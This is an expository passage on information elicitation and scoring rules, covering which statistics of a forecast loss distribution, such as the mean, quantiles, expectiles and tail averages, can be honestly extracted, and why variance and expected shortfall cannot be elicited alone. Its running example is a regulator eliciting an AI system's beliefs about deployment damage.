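# Which parts of an AI's beliefs about risk can incentives truthfully extract

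## Background: predictions, scores and honest reports

Information elicitation is the study of how to reward forecasters so that honest reports earn them the highest expected reward. In *Recent Trends in Information Elicitation*, Frongillo and Waggoner describe the field as designing incentives for agents who will report whatever earns them the most. The theory began with weather forecasters and later spread to economics, psychology and finance. It applies to any forecaster that responds to rewards, which can include an AI system.

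Suppose a regulator asks an AI system to give a number for how much damage its deployment might do over the coming year. At the end of the year, the regulator adds up the actual damage and uses a formula to calculate a reward from the system's answer and that total. The formula doesn't use the system's actual beliefs as an input. Even so, for some questions, a formula exists that gives the honest answer a higher expected reward, judged by the system's own beliefs, than any other answer. No such formula exists for other questions, including those about several of the numbers people most want to know about catastrophes.

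### A forecast and the numbers computed from it

A forecaster seldom expects one particular loss. It spreads probability over many possible losses, and the full list of losses with their probabilities is its predictive distribution. A statistic is any number computed from that distribution, such as its mean. (Much of the literature says "property" or "functional" instead.)

I use one hypothetical example for all the results that follow. An AI system assigns probabilities to the possible losses from one year of its deployment: 0.98 to no loss, 0.015 to a loss of $1 billion, 0.004 to a loss of $10 billion and 0.001 to a loss of $100 billion.

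| Statistic | Arithmetic | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 × 0.015 + 10 × 0.004 + 100 × 0.001 | 0.155 |
| Variance | (1² × 0.015 + 10² × 0.004 + 100² × 0.001) − 0.155² = 10.415 − 0.024 | 10.39 |
| Probability of a loss of at least 10 | 0.004 + 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Probability of a loss of at least 100 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 99% quantile | P(loss ≤ 0) = 0.98, too low; P(loss ≤ 1) = 0.995, enough | 1 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1% | (100 × 0.001 + 10 × 0.004 + 1 × 0.005) / 0.01 | 14.5 |
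| Worst case | largest loss with a probability above zero | 100 |

The quantile in the table is the smallest loss that the outcome stays at or below with probability at least 99%. *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (Taggart and Loveday, 2026) uses the same convention, which is needed because a distribution that jumps from value to value may have no loss that the outcome stays within with probability exactly 99%. Expected shortfall is the average loss over the worst 1% of cases. The losses of 100 and 10 fill only half of that 1%, so the other half (the 0.005 in the arithmetic) comes from the cases with a loss of 1.

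The table also shows that an ordinary question about risk can be ambiguous. If asked "how bad could it get?", this system could answer 1, 14.5 or 100 without lying, or even 0.155 if it took the question to be about the average. Each number also leaves out much of what the system believes about the loss. A second system that assigned probability 1 to a loss of exactly 0.155 would report the same mean. A third that put its last thousandth of probability on a loss of 100,000 instead of 100 would report the same 99% quantile.

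### Scoring a single number

A score is a penalty computed from the report and the outcome. Lower scores are always better here, and a reward is a score with its sign reversed. The most familiar score is squared error, which is (x − y)² for a report x and an actual loss y.

When it chooses its report, the forecaster doesn't know y. It can only work out the penalty it should expect, averaging over its predictive distribution. Call the uncertain loss Y and its mean m, and split the error into two pieces, x − Y = (x − m) + (m − Y). Squaring and averaging gives

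E(x − Y)² = (x − m)² + 2(x − m) · E(m − Y) + E(m − Y)².

The middle term is zero because Y differs from its mean by zero on average. The last term is the variance, which the report doesn't affect. The first term, (x − m)², is zero when the forecaster reports its mean and positive otherwise. Brehmer (2017), in *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management*, proves the same result for forecasts of several quantities at once.

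In the running example, the system expects a penalty of 10.391 if it reports its mean of 0.155. Reporting 0 raises the expected penalty to 10.415, and reporting 1 raises it to 11.105. Reporting its worst case of 100, perhaps out of caution, raises it to about 9,979.

The best report depends on the score. Under absolute error, where the penalty is the distance between x and y, the best report is the median, the value that splits the probability in half. The median here is 0. A system that reports 0 expects a penalty of 0.155, while one that reports its mean expects about 0.304. So if a regulator wanted the mean but scored by absolute error, a rational system would report 0, and the regulator would wrongly conclude that there was nothing to worry about.

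A simulation in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2010) shows how badly this mismatch can mislead. Three forecasters predicted a volatile asset price on 100,000 successive days. A "statistician" knew the process behind the price and reported its true mean for each day. An "optimist" always predicted 5 and a "pessimist" always predicted 0.05. Under squared error the statistician came first, with an average penalty of 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. Under absolute error the pessimist narrowly beat the statistician, 0.96 to 0.97. Under a third common measure, which divides the error by the forecast, the optimist won. The forecasters' knowledge was the same in all three rankings. Gneiting concludes that whoever asks for a forecast must either disclose the score in advance or name the statistic they want and use a score that fits it.

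"Fits" has an exact meaning. A score is consistent for a statistic if, whatever the forecaster's predictive distribution, reporting the statistic's true value gives an expected score at least as low as any other report would. It is strictly consistent if every other report gives a higher expected score. A score that gives the same penalty for every report is consistent for every statistic, but it gives the forecaster no incentive to be honest. A statistic is elicitable if at least one strictly consistent score exists for it. The argument above therefore proves that the mean is elicitable, with squared error as the score.

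"Whatever the predictive distribution" always means "whatever distribution within some stated class", which matters for losses with extreme tails. For squared error, the class has to exclude distributions with infinite variance. Under such a distribution the expected squared error is infinite for every report, so all reports tie and the incentive disappears. This is easy to fix for the mean. Squared error expands to x² − 2xy + y², and the y² term makes the expected value infinite but doesn't depend on the report. Dropping it leaves the score x² − 2xy, whose expected value, x² − 2xm, is finite whenever the mean m is, and lowest at x = m. Brehmer uses a wider family of scores, which includes this one, to show that the mean is elicitable even where the variance is infinite.

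### Scoring a whole distribution

The forecaster could also report a probability for every possible outcome. A rule for scoring such a report is called a scoring rule. The obvious rule, which gives the forecaster a score equal to the probability it assigned to the outcome that occurs, rewards exaggeration. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, imagines a friend who is paid this way and thinks tomorrow will be sunny with probability 70%, cloudy with 20% and rainy with 10%. If she reports these probabilities honestly, her expected payment is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54. If she claims to be certain of sun, it is 0.70.

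This fault would be serious for rare disasters. Under the same payment rule, the system in the running example expects about 0.961 if it reports its honest probabilities and 0.98 if it reports that a loss is impossible. It therefore does best by leaving out the tail, the part of the forecast that the regulator was asking about.

A scoring rule is strictly proper if the forecaster's expected score is lowest when it reports its actual probabilities, and only then. Without the "only then" the rule is merely proper. (Usage varies. Neyman says "proper" for the strict version, and Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that an influential part of the literature counts higher scores as better, although most recent work treats scores as penalties.)

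The oldest strictly proper rule is the Brier score. For each possible outcome, it takes the reported probability, subtracts 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it didn't, and squares the difference. The score is the sum of these squares. The proof that it is strictly proper is the same as the proof for the mean. A variable that equals 1 when an outcome happens and 0 otherwise has that outcome's probability as its mean, so reporting the honest probability of each outcome minimizes the expected squared error. A lie raises the expected penalty by the sum of the squared gaps between reported and believed probabilities. In the example, denying any chance of loss raises it by 0.02² + 0.015² + 0.004² + 0.001² = 0.000642, so honesty is the better choice, but only by a small margin.

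Any score that is consistent for a statistic can also score a reported distribution, by computing the statistic from the distribution and scoring the result. Gneiting shows that this always yields a proper scoring rule, though generally not a strictly proper one. For example, if squared error applies only to the mean of the reported distribution, every distribution with a mean of 0.155 earns the same score, so the forecaster can report any tail that keeps the mean the same.

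Strictly proper rules make it possible to collect the whole distribution honestly, then compute the variance, the worst case or any other statistic from it. Frongillo and Kash (2018), in *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties*, acknowledge that we can obtain every statistic indirectly in this way. However, the report can be too long to be practical. The toy example needs only three probabilities, because it allows only four losses and the fourth probability follows from the rest. Real losses can take any value, and a full distribution over them in general requires an unlimited list of numbers. Frongillo and Kash therefore ask how few numbers are enough to obtain a given statistic. Whether one number is enough depends on whether the statistic is elicitable.

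### What the theory takes for granted

All of this rests on assumptions that most papers state only briefly. One is that the forecaster wants only to minimize its expected score and does not care how much the score varies. Economists call such an agent risk neutral, and Carvalho (2015), in *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*, describes risk neutrality as the implicit assumption behind proper scoring rules.

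It can change the report. Suppose a forecaster is penalised by squared error but minimises the expected square root of the penalty, so that a penalty of 10,000 counts only a hundred times as much as a penalty of 1. The square root of squared error is absolute error, so in the running example this forecaster would report 0 instead of 0.155, with the same beliefs.

The theory also assumes that the report has no effect on the outcome. Neyman relies on this when he says that adding any function of the outcome to a proper score leaves it proper, "since the expert has no control over the realized outcome". Dropping the term y² from squared error, as above, relies on the same assumption. If the forecaster could influence the loss, that term would give it a reason to prefer small losses, so removing the term would change its behaviour.

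Finally, someone has to observe the outcome. *Elicitability* (Azrieli, Chambers and colleagues, 2023) studies cases where the person who pays for a report sees only data related to the quantity of interest. In its example, a drug company knows more than its regulator about the share of patients whom a drug helps, and the regulator can check the company's report only against its own trials. With one patient's result, the regulator can pay the company in a way that rewards an honest report of its average estimate of that share. With two patients' results, it can also elicit the variance of the company's belief about the share, but no finite number of patients is enough to elicit the median. Both assumptions about the outcome are harder to meet when the outcome is a catastrophe.

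An honest report here is one that matches what the forecaster believes, even if that belief is badly wrong. A strictly consistent score gives the forecaster a reason to report honestly. It also gives the forecaster some reason to look for better information, which generally earns a better expected score, but Frongillo and Waggoner treat the question of how to reward that effort as its own branch of the field.

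### A short history

The subject goes back to *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), an article by a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. Brier complained that existing ways of grading forecasts tempted forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system", since it was often easier to work out what the grading favoured than what the weather would do. He proposed what is now called the Brier score. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, John McCarthy was the first to state the idea of a proper scoring rule clearly, in 1956. In 1971 the statistician Leonard Savage worked out which scores make the mean the best report. Kent Osband extended the question to statistics in general in 1985, in work that Gneiting calls fundamental and that was still unpublished 25 years later. Nicolas Lambert, David Pennock and Yoav Shoham introduced the term "elicitable" in 2008.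 Gneiting's 2011 journal paper brought this work together and applied it to finance, showing that expected shortfall, a popular measure in bank regulation, is not elicitable.

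## Threshold probabilities, quantiles and other statistics that can be elicited alone

Unlike expected shortfall, several statistics about large losses have strictly consistent scores of their own. With the right score, a regulator can get an honest answer about how likely the loss is to reach a given amount, what amount it will stay within with a given probability, and how large it will be on average if it exceeds a threshold fixed in advance. The expectile, a generalization of the mean, also has such a score.

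### The probability of reaching a threshold

Suppose the regulator asks for the probability that next year's loss will be at least $10 billion. For a single yes-or-no question like this one, the Brier score can be cut down to (p − y)², where p is the reported probability and y is 1 if the loss reaches that amount and 0 if it doesn't. (Adding the squares for both outcomes would only double it.) A forecaster that believes the probability is q expects a penalty of

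q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p².

The derivative of the expected penalty with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the expected penalty falls until p reaches q and then rises. In the running example, q is 0.005, and the system's expected penalty is 0.004975 if it reports q and 0.005 if it reports zero.

The logarithmic score is the main alternative. Its penalty is −log p if the event happens and −log(1 − p) if it doesn't. The derivative of the expected penalty is (p − q)/(p(1 − p)), so the best report is again q. Unlike the Brier score, the log score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster that reports zero if the event then happens, so a system that believes the probability is 0.005 would never report zero. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, the forecasting platform Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, and its rival Metaculus uses the log score.

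Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, describe a way to see how the Brier and log scores differ. Suppose a regulator can buy a precaution that costs a fraction θ of the harm it would prevent, and buys it whenever the reported probability is above θ. If the regulator buys it and the event doesn't happen, it has wasted θ. If the regulator doesn't buy it and the event happens, it is worse off by 1 − θ than it would have been with perfect foresight. An honest report leads to the better choice at every value of θ, so any weighted average of these losses is a proper score. Weighting all values of θ equally gives the Brier score (up to a factor of 2). The log score uses weights of 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which are largest near 0 and 1, so it puts much more emphasis on mistakes that would matter to a regulator with a very cheap precaution against a very unlikely harm.

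A threshold probability doesn't show how far past $10 billion the loss might go. To find out more, the regulator can ask about more thresholds and add up the Brier scores. Each report affects only its own term in the sum, so the forecaster has no reason to distort one report to improve the score on another. In the running example, the honest reports are 0.02 for a loss of at least $1 billion, 0.005 for at least $10 billion and 0.001 for at least $100 billion. These three probabilities determine the whole distribution in the example. For real losses, they would be three points on an exceedance curve, which gives the probability that the loss reaches each possible amount.

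The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the sum to every threshold at once. If F(x) is the reported probability that the loss will be at most x, then

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the actual loss is at most x and 0 otherwise. At each x, the integrand is the Brier score for that threshold. Waghmare and Ziegel note that the CRPS is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean, and that meteorologists use it more than any other score for quantities that can take any value. If the forecaster claims to know the loss exactly, the score shrinks to absolute error.

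The integral weights every dollar of threshold equally, a choice that gives wide ranges of thresholds more influence on the score. In the running example, an honest system expects a CRPS of about 0.154. Thresholds between $0 and $1 billion contribute 0.020, those between $1 billion and $10 billion contribute 0.045, and those between $10 billion and $100 billion contribute 0.090. The last range contributes more than half only because it is $90 billion wide.

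### Quantiles

A regulator may prefer to fix the probability and ask for the amount, such as the loss that the outcome will stay within with probability 99%. Banks call this quantile value at risk, and the Basel II rules based their minimum capital on it. The standard score for a quantile at level α is the pinball loss, which is α(y − x) when the loss y is above the report x and (1 − α)(x − y) when it is below. At the 99% level, the penalty is 99 cents for each dollar of underestimate and one cent for each dollar of overestimate.

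To see why the honest report is best, suppose the forecaster raises its report by a tiny amount ε. With probability F(x), the loss is at or below x, and the penalty goes up by (1 − α)ε. With probability 1 − F(x), the loss is above x, and the penalty goes down by αε. The expected change is

ε[(1 − α)F(x) − α(1 − F(x))] = ε[F(x) − α].

Raising the report x lowers the expected penalty while F(x) is below α and increases it once F(x) is above α. In the running example, F is 0.98 between 0 and 1, so each extra billion in the report lowers the expected penalty by 0.01. F is 0.995 between 1 and 10, so each extra billion in that range increases the expected penalty by 0.005. The best report is therefore 1, with an expected penalty of 0.143, compared with 0.153 for a report of 0 and 0.188 for a report of 10.

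The pinball loss belongs to a larger family. Under mild regularity conditions, Gneiting reports, the consistent scores for an α-quantile are exactly those of the form

(1{x ≥ y} − α)(g(x) − g(y)),

where g is a function that never decreases. The pinball loss is the case g(x) = x. If g always increases, the score is strictly consistent wherever g(Y) has a finite expected value. Kiefer (2016), in *Incentive-Compatible Elicitation of Quantiles*, has a short proof for smooth g: the derivative of the expected penalty is the slope of g times F(x) − α, which is zero at the same place whatever g is.

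Kiefer also shows that the regulator can't elicit a 99% quantile by fixing the probability at 99%, letting the forecaster choose the amount x, and applying the Brier score to the claim that the loss will be at most x. The penalty would be 0.01² if the claim came true and 0.99² if it didn't, so the forecaster would name an amount so large that the claim could hardly fail. In the running example it would name 100 or more, which has little to do with its 99% quantile.

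The pinball loss has the usual weakness that a risk-averse forecaster may distort its report. Kiefer's remedy is a lottery with one fixed prize. After the forecaster reports x, a computer draws a random amount ξ. If ξ is above x, the forecaster wins the prize if the actual loss is at most ξ. Otherwise it wins the prize with probability 99%. Since the prize never varies, the best report is the one that maximizes the chance of winning, whatever the forecaster's attitude to risk. In the running example, if the computer draws 5, a bet on the loss wins with probability 0.995, which is better than 99%. If the computer draws 0.5, the bet wins with probability 0.98, which is worse. By reporting 1, the system gets the better option in both cases. Kiefer's unknown is a default rate, which lies between 0 and 1, so a regulator with unbounded losses would first have to map them onto such a range.

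A quantile isn't always a single number. In the running example, the system thinks the loss will be at most 10 with probability exactly 0.999, and it gives no probability to anything between 10 and 100. For the 99.9% quantile, F(x) − α is therefore zero between those two values, so every report from 10 to 100 has the same expected penalty (0.0998). Ehm and colleagues treat the whole closed interval as the quantile. Under that definition the pinball loss is still strictly consistent, because every report outside the interval has a higher expected penalty. Another convention defines the quantile as the smallest number in the interval, here 10, but the pinball loss gives the forecaster no incentive to report 10 rather than any other number in it.

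An exact tie like this is a coincidence, but a small change in belief near a tie can still move the quantile a long way. If the system raised the probability of the largest loss from 0.0009 to 0.0011, taking the difference from the probability of no loss, its 99.9% quantile would jump from 10 to 100. Catastrophic losses can easily have such gaps, when an accident is either contained or very large. An auditor who saw the quantile jump tenfold might suspect a change of method or a lie, even though the system's beliefs had barely changed.

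Ehm and colleagues prove that if two reports of a quantile lie on the same side of the true value, the nearer one never has a worse expected score. They prove the same for expectiles.

### The average loss beyond a fixed threshold

Neither a quantile nor a threshold probability depends on how bad the losses beyond it are. To find that out, the regulator can ask: if the loss does reach $10 billion, how large will it be on average? In the running example the answer is

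(10 × 0.004 + 100 × 0.001) / (0.004 + 0.001) = 0.14 / 0.005 = 28.

The expected loss, given that the loss reaches a threshold, is a ratio of two expectations. It can be elicited with a squared-error penalty that applies only when the loss reaches the threshold. If the threshold is 10, and the AI believes the loss will be 10 with probability 0.004, 100 with probability 0.001, and otherwise below 10, then the expected penalty for a report of x is 0.004(x − 10)² + 0.001(x − 100)². This equals 6.48 + 0.005(x − 28)², which is lowest at x = 28.

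This follows from a general theorem that Gneiting proves. Multiplying any strictly consistent score by a weight that depends only on the outcome gives a score that is strictly consistent for the same statistic of a reweighted distribution, in which each outcome's probability is multiplied by its weight and the total is rescaled to 1. If the weight is 1 for losses at or above the threshold and 0 for losses below it, the reweighted distribution is the distribution of the loss given that it reaches the threshold, and its mean is 28. The theorem applies only if the forecaster thinks the loss has some chance of reaching the threshold. If the forecaster thinks a loss of 10 or more is impossible, it expects no penalty for any answer, and the question has no true answer.

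The weight has to depend on the outcome, not the report. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (Emmer, Kratz and Tasche, 2015) uses this statistic as one step in a procedure for expected shortfall, but the score printed in its proof applies only when the report, rather than the loss, is above the threshold. With the score as printed, a forecaster could avoid all penalties by reporting a number below the threshold. Gneiting's theorem gives the correct version, so the paper's conclusion about the statistic still holds.

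The regulator must also fix the threshold in advance, because the average depends on it. The same beliefs give an average of 7.75 for losses of at least 1, 28 for losses of at least 10 and 100 for losses of at least 100. If the regulator decides only afterwards which losses counted as catastrophes, the forecaster's report will also depend on its guess about where the regulator will set the threshold. Letting the forecaster choose the threshold is worse, since it could choose one above every loss it thinks possible and expect no penalty. Setting the threshold at the forecaster's own 99% quantile leads to expected shortfall, which has no strictly consistent score.

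A tail average reported alone can cause needless alarm, because it would still be 28 if the probability of reaching 10 were one in a billion. It makes more sense to ask for the threshold probability as well and score the two separately. Their product, 0.005 × 28 = 0.14, is the part of the mean loss that comes from losses of 10 or more, which here is nearly all of the total of 0.155.

### Expectiles and coherent risk measures

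The pinball loss is a lopsided version of absolute error. A lopsided version of squared error charges τ(y − x)² when the loss is above the report and (1 − τ)(x − y)² when it is below. The best report under it is the expectile at level τ, which Newey and Powell introduced in 1987. Setting the derivative of the expected penalty to zero shows that the expectile is the number x for which

τ × (expected amount by which the loss exceeds x) = (1 − τ) × (expected amount by which it falls short of x).

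At a level of one half, this gives the mean. At 99% in the running example, the answer x lies between 1 and 10. The expected excess over x is then 0.004(10 − x) + 0.001(100 − x) = 0.14 − 0.005x. The expected amount by which the loss falls below x is 0.98x + 0.015(x − 1) = 0.995x − 0.015. Substituting both into the equation gives x = 0.13875/0.0149 ≈ 9.31.

Unlike the quantile, the 99% expectile depends on the size of the worst losses. If the largest loss were 100,000 instead of 100, the expectile would rise to about 9,016.

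The main reason that risk theorists took an interest in expectiles is coherence. Philippe Artzner and three coauthors proposed in 1999 that a sensible measure of risk should meet four conditions. Here they are for losses, as Emmer and colleagues state them:

- If one loss is never larger than another, its risk is no larger either.
- Taking a sure amount off the loss takes the same amount off the risk.
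- Doubling the loss doubles the risk, and likewise for any other multiple.
- The risk of two losses combined is at most the sum of their separate risks.

Quantiles can fail the last condition. Suppose three AI systems run independently, each with the loss distribution of the running example. Each has a 99% quantile of 1, so the quantiles add up to 3. But the probability that all three losses stay at 1 or below is only 0.995³, or about 98.5%, and the 99% quantile of the combined loss is 10. A regulator who checked each system separately and added up the results would badly underestimate the combined quantile. With expectiles the sum errs on the safe side, because three times 9.31 is 27.9 and the 99% expectile of the combined loss is about 23.1.

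Expected shortfall is also coherent, but it is not elicitable. In *Coherence and elicitability*, Ziegel (2013) considered risk measures that depend only on the probabilities of the losses, which include all the common ones. She found that only expectiles are both coherent and elicitable (for losses, those at levels of one half and above). So a regulator who wants a single number with both properties must use an expectile and can choose only its level.

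Despite this argument for expectiles, Emmer and colleagues conclude that there isn't enough evidence to replace expected shortfall with them across the board. They point out that expectiles can show a benefit from diversification where there is none. Suppose that in the running example the developer pays the first $10 billion of any loss and the state pays the rest. The two shares never offset each other, since the state pays only when the developer has already paid in full. Yet the 99% expectiles of the shares are about $3.33 billion and $8.11 billion, which add up to $11.45 billion, while the expectile of the whole loss is only $9.31 billion, an apparent gain from diversification. Quantiles and expected shortfall add up exactly in such cases.

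Expectiles are also hard to explain. Ehm and colleagues quote a complaint that they "lack an intuitive interpretation", and offer one based on tax. An investor who pays tax on profits but can deduct only part of any loss should invest when a certain expectile of the future revenue is above the cost. If profits are taxed at 50% and losses are not deductible, that expectile is at level one third. But the 99% level corresponds to an investor who pays no tax on profits and gets back about 99% of any loss, which is an unfamiliar situation.

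It is more natural to interpret the expectile as a reserve. *Multivariate Geometric Expectiles* (2017) describes it as the money that must be added to a position to reach a chosen ratio of expected gains to expected losses. If the developer in the running example set aside $9.31 billion, the expected unused part of the reserve would be 99 times the expected overrun. *Tail Risk and Systemic Risk Estimation of Cryptocurrencies* (2023) contrasts the expectile with value at risk, which depends on the ratio of the probabilities of gain and loss rather than the ratio of their expected sizes. The expectile's meaning is clear enough, but few people have an intuitive sense of what a ratio of 99 to 1 implies.

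A 99% expectile also isn't an amount that the loss stays within 99% of the time. Fernandes, Henriques and Mendes (2026), in *Estimation risk in conditional expectiles*, note that for a normal distribution the 1% quantile is close to the 0.145% expectile, so expectiles need different levels from those usually used for quantiles. In the running example, the 99% expectile is 9.31 and the 99% quantile is 1, so the paper's statement that expectiles always lie below quantiles at the same high level can't be right in general.

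Their main argument for expectiles is that they can be estimated more precisely. In cryptocurrency data, their prediction intervals for value at risk at the 1% level were 11% to 51% wider than those for expectiles at the same level, and the intervals for expected shortfall were 122% to 184% wider. Some of that advantage may arise because a 1% expectile is often less extreme than a 1% quantile, and so easier to estimate.

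### Relabelled reports and losses without a mean

Many other statistics are relabelled versions of these. Any one-to-one relabelling of an elicitable statistic is also elicitable, a result that Gneiting credits to Osband and calls a revelation principle. The regulator converts the report back and applies the original score. For example, an engineer might prefer to describe a yearly probability of 0.005 as a 200-year event. If the report is r years, the regulator can score it with (1/r − y)², and the best report for that probability is 200.

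The regulator has to convert only the report and leave the outcome unchanged. Because losses range from millions to trillions, people may want to put both on a logarithmic scale. This does no harm for a quantile, because the quantile of the logarithm is the logarithm of the quantile, but it distorts the mean. If the regulator in the running example applied squared error to log(1 + loss) for both the report and the outcome, the best report would be about 0.025, or $25 million, while the true mean is $155 million.

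Gneiting also sets out the full families of scores for means and expectiles, as he does for quantiles. For the mean, under similar regularity conditions, they are the functions

φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x),

where φ is a convex function, one whose graph curves upwards or runs straight. Squared error is the case φ(x) = x². Multiplying by τ when the loss is above the report, and by 1 − τ otherwise, gives the family for expectiles. The choice of φ doesn't change the best report, but it does decide which distributions the score can handle, because the expected value of φ(Y) has to be finite. Emmer and colleagues use φ(x) = x²/(1 + |x|), which grows only in proportion to x for large losses and so needs only a finite mean.

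No choice of φ helps when the mean is infinite. For example, a loss might exceed t billion dollars with probability 1/t, for every t from 1 upwards. Its mean and its average beyond any fixed threshold are infinite, and its expectiles don't exist. But the probability of exceeding $10 billion is 0.1, and the Brier score can elicit it because the score never exceeds 1. The 99% quantile is also finite, at $100 billion. *Lambda-Quantiles Under the Microscope* (Bellini and Liebrich, 2026) lists this as an advantage of quantiles for very heavy-tailed risks. The plain pinball loss would have an infinite expected value for every report, but a bounded g, such as g(x) = x/(1 + x), restores the incentive to report truthfully.

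## Why variance cannot be elicited alone

A system that is certain to cause $155 million of damage has the same mean loss as the system in the running example, but its losses are far more predictable. The usual measure of this difference is the variance, the average squared distance between the loss and its mean. It is 0 for the predictable system and 10.39 for the other. But if a system reports only the variance, no score makes the honest answer the only best answer. The proof also rules out many other statistics.

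### The level set test

Suppose that some statistic has a strictly consistent score S, and that the statistic has the same value t under two different beliefs, A and B. A system that holds either belief expects a lower penalty from reporting t than from reporting anything else. Now take a system that gives probability λ to belief B being right and 1 − λ to belief A. Its expected penalty for a report x is the weighted average

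(1 − λ) · E_A S(x, Y) + λ · E_B S(x, Y).

Both expected values are lowest only at x = t, so their average is too. This makes t the only best report under the mixture. Since the score is strictly consistent, t must also be the true value of the statistic under the mixture.

A level set is the set of all distributions that share one value of a statistic. The argument shows that every level set of an elicitable statistic is convex, meaning that a mixture of two of its members is also a member. Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, credit the result to Osband (1985) and note that it also holds for several statistics reported together.

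Variance cannot be elicited alone. A system that is certain of no loss and one that is certain of a $10 billion loss both have a variance of 0. A third system that gives each outcome a probability of one half has a mean of $5 billion, and the loss is sure to be $5 billion away from it, so its variance is 25 (in squared billions of dollars). If a strictly consistent score for variance existed, the third system would have to report 0 instead of 25, because 0 would be the best report under either outcome.

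The failure also occurs with beliefs less extreme than certainty. If two beliefs have the same variance but means that differ by d, their mixture has a variance higher by λ(1 − λ)d². For example, adding $10 billion to every loss in the running example leaves the variance at 10.39, but an even mixture of the original and shifted distributions has a variance of 35.39. Incentives can elicit variance alone only if the beliefs that the system might hold are restricted. If the regulator somehow knew that the system's distribution was exponential, for instance, the mean and variance could each be calculated from the other.

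Expected shortfall fails the same test.

### Passing the test is not enough

The mode, the most likely outcome, has convex level sets, because if one loss is the most likely under two beliefs, it is also the most likely under any mixture of them. Yet Frongillo and Kash give the mode as their example of a statistic that meets this condition and still isn't elicitable.

When only a few losses are possible, ties are the only problem. The regulator can charge a penalty of 1 if the reported loss doesn't happen and 0 if it does. The expected penalty is then 1 minus the probability of the reported loss, which is lowest for the most likely loss. But a system that thinks losses of 0 and 10 are equally likely has no reason to prefer either answer. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, turn this into a second test. A statistic isn't elicitable if it has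 different values under beliefs A and B and takes only those two values on every mixture that gives B weight λ and A weight 1 − λ. The difference between the two reports' expected penalties changes linearly with λ. One report has the lower expected penalty when λ is 0 and the other when λ is 1, so the difference is zero somewhere in between. The two reports tie there, although elicitability requires one of them to be the only best report.

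So a question with a fixed list of answers has no strictly consistent score if each belief makes exactly one answer true. *Multi-Observation Elicitation* (Casalaina-Martin, Frongillo and colleagues, 2017) avoids the problem by accepting either answer when two tie, much as the previous section accepted any number in an interval as the 99.9% quantile. This makes the mode of a short list of losses elicitable.

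For losses on a continuous scale, the allowance doesn't help. The mode is then the point where the probability density is highest, and the height of a peak has little to do with how much probability lies under it. Suppose a system is almost certain that the loss will be under $1 billion and spreads that probability thinly over the whole range. It also sees a one-in-a-million chance of a loss within a particular $500 band near $10 billion. The density in that band is about twice the density below $1 billion, so the mode is near $10 billion. But a one-in-a-million chance hardly changes the expected penalty of any report, unless the score is enormous in that band. Making the chance still smaller, and the band narrower to match, keeps the mode where it is and makes the effect on the expected penalty as small as one likes. A report that was best without the band therefore still beats $10 billion.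 (Brehmer and Strokorb cite a 2014 paper by Heinrich for the general proof.)

The mode does not change continuously, since a tiny change in belief can move it a long way. For a statistic that changes continuously, a standard way to build a score starts from a function V(x, y) whose expected value is negative when the report x is too low, zero when it is right and positive when it is too high. For the mean, V is x − y. For a quantile at level α, V is 1 − α when the loss y is at most x and −α otherwise. Adding up V over all reports from a fixed starting point to x gives a score whose expected value falls until x reaches the true value and then rises. Starting from 0, the mean's V gives x²/2 − xy, which is half the score x² − 2xy from the background section.

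Such a V is called an identification function. Fissler and Ziegel cite a 2014 paper by Steinwart and colleagues for the close link between having one and being elicitable. Under technical conditions, a statistic with convex level sets has an identification function if it takes a single real value, changes continuously with the beliefs and isn't constant across any small neighborhood of them. Passing Osband's test is enough to show that such a statistic is elicitable.

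### Reporting the mean as well

The regulator can still get the variance by asking for two numbers. The variance is the mean of the squared loss minus the square of the mean loss, and squared error elicits both of these means. If the system reports a for the mean loss and b for the mean squared loss, the penalty is

(a − y)² + (b − y²)².

Each report affects only its own term. In the running example, the best reports are 0.155 and 10.415, and the regulator uses them to compute the variance, 10.415 − 0.155² = 10.39. The regulator can drop the y⁴ term, just as it could drop y² when scoring the mean, so only the variance has to be finite.

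The system can also report its mean m and its variance v directly, and the regulator can work out the mean squared loss as v + m². The penalty becomes

(m − y)² + (v + m² − y²)².

Because the conversion is one-to-one, no other pair does as well as the honest one, so Fissler and Ziegel conclude that the mean and variance are jointly elicitable.

A score that looks more natural goes badly wrong. Since the variance is the expected squared distance from the mean, a regulator might compare v with the squared distance between the outcome and the reported mean:

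(m − y)² + (v − (y − m)²)².

The system can choose a false mean that makes the squared distance easier to predict. In the running example, its best report is a mean of about 47 and a variance of about 2,215. A mean of 47 is roughly halfway between the most common loss and the worst, so the squared distance is close to 2,200 if there is no loss and about 2,800 if the loss is 100. The false report lowers the expected penalty from about 99,000 to about 5,500. The earlier score avoids this because it compares the reports only with y and y², which the system's reports can't change.

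"Jointly elicitable" means that the mean and variance can be elicited as a pair, which doesn't guarantee that the variance can be elicited alone. Suppose the regulator has no use for the mean and drops the term (m − y)². The remaining penalty depends on the report only through v + m², so every pair for which that sum is 10.415 is equally good. The honest pair is one of them, but so is a mean of 3 with a variance of 1.415, or a mean of 3.227 with a variance of 0. A system that wanted to look predictable could falsely report a variance of 0 without expecting a larger penalty. Even when the mean is scored, an outside reason to misstate it will distort the variance too. If the system reports a mean of 1, for example, the variance that minimizes its expected penalty is 9.415.

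The variance can be elicited alone if the regulator already knows the mean. Among beliefs with the same mean, the variance is the mean squared loss minus a constant, so squared error elicits it. Brehmer and Strokorb call a statistic like this conditionally elicitable. If the regulator's figure for the mean is wrong by some amount, the best report is too high by the square of that amount. For rare and very large losses, this may not matter much. In the running example, a regulator who assumed a mean of 0 would get 10.415 instead of 10.391, an error of about 0.2%.

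### Yes-or-no events and repeated outcomes

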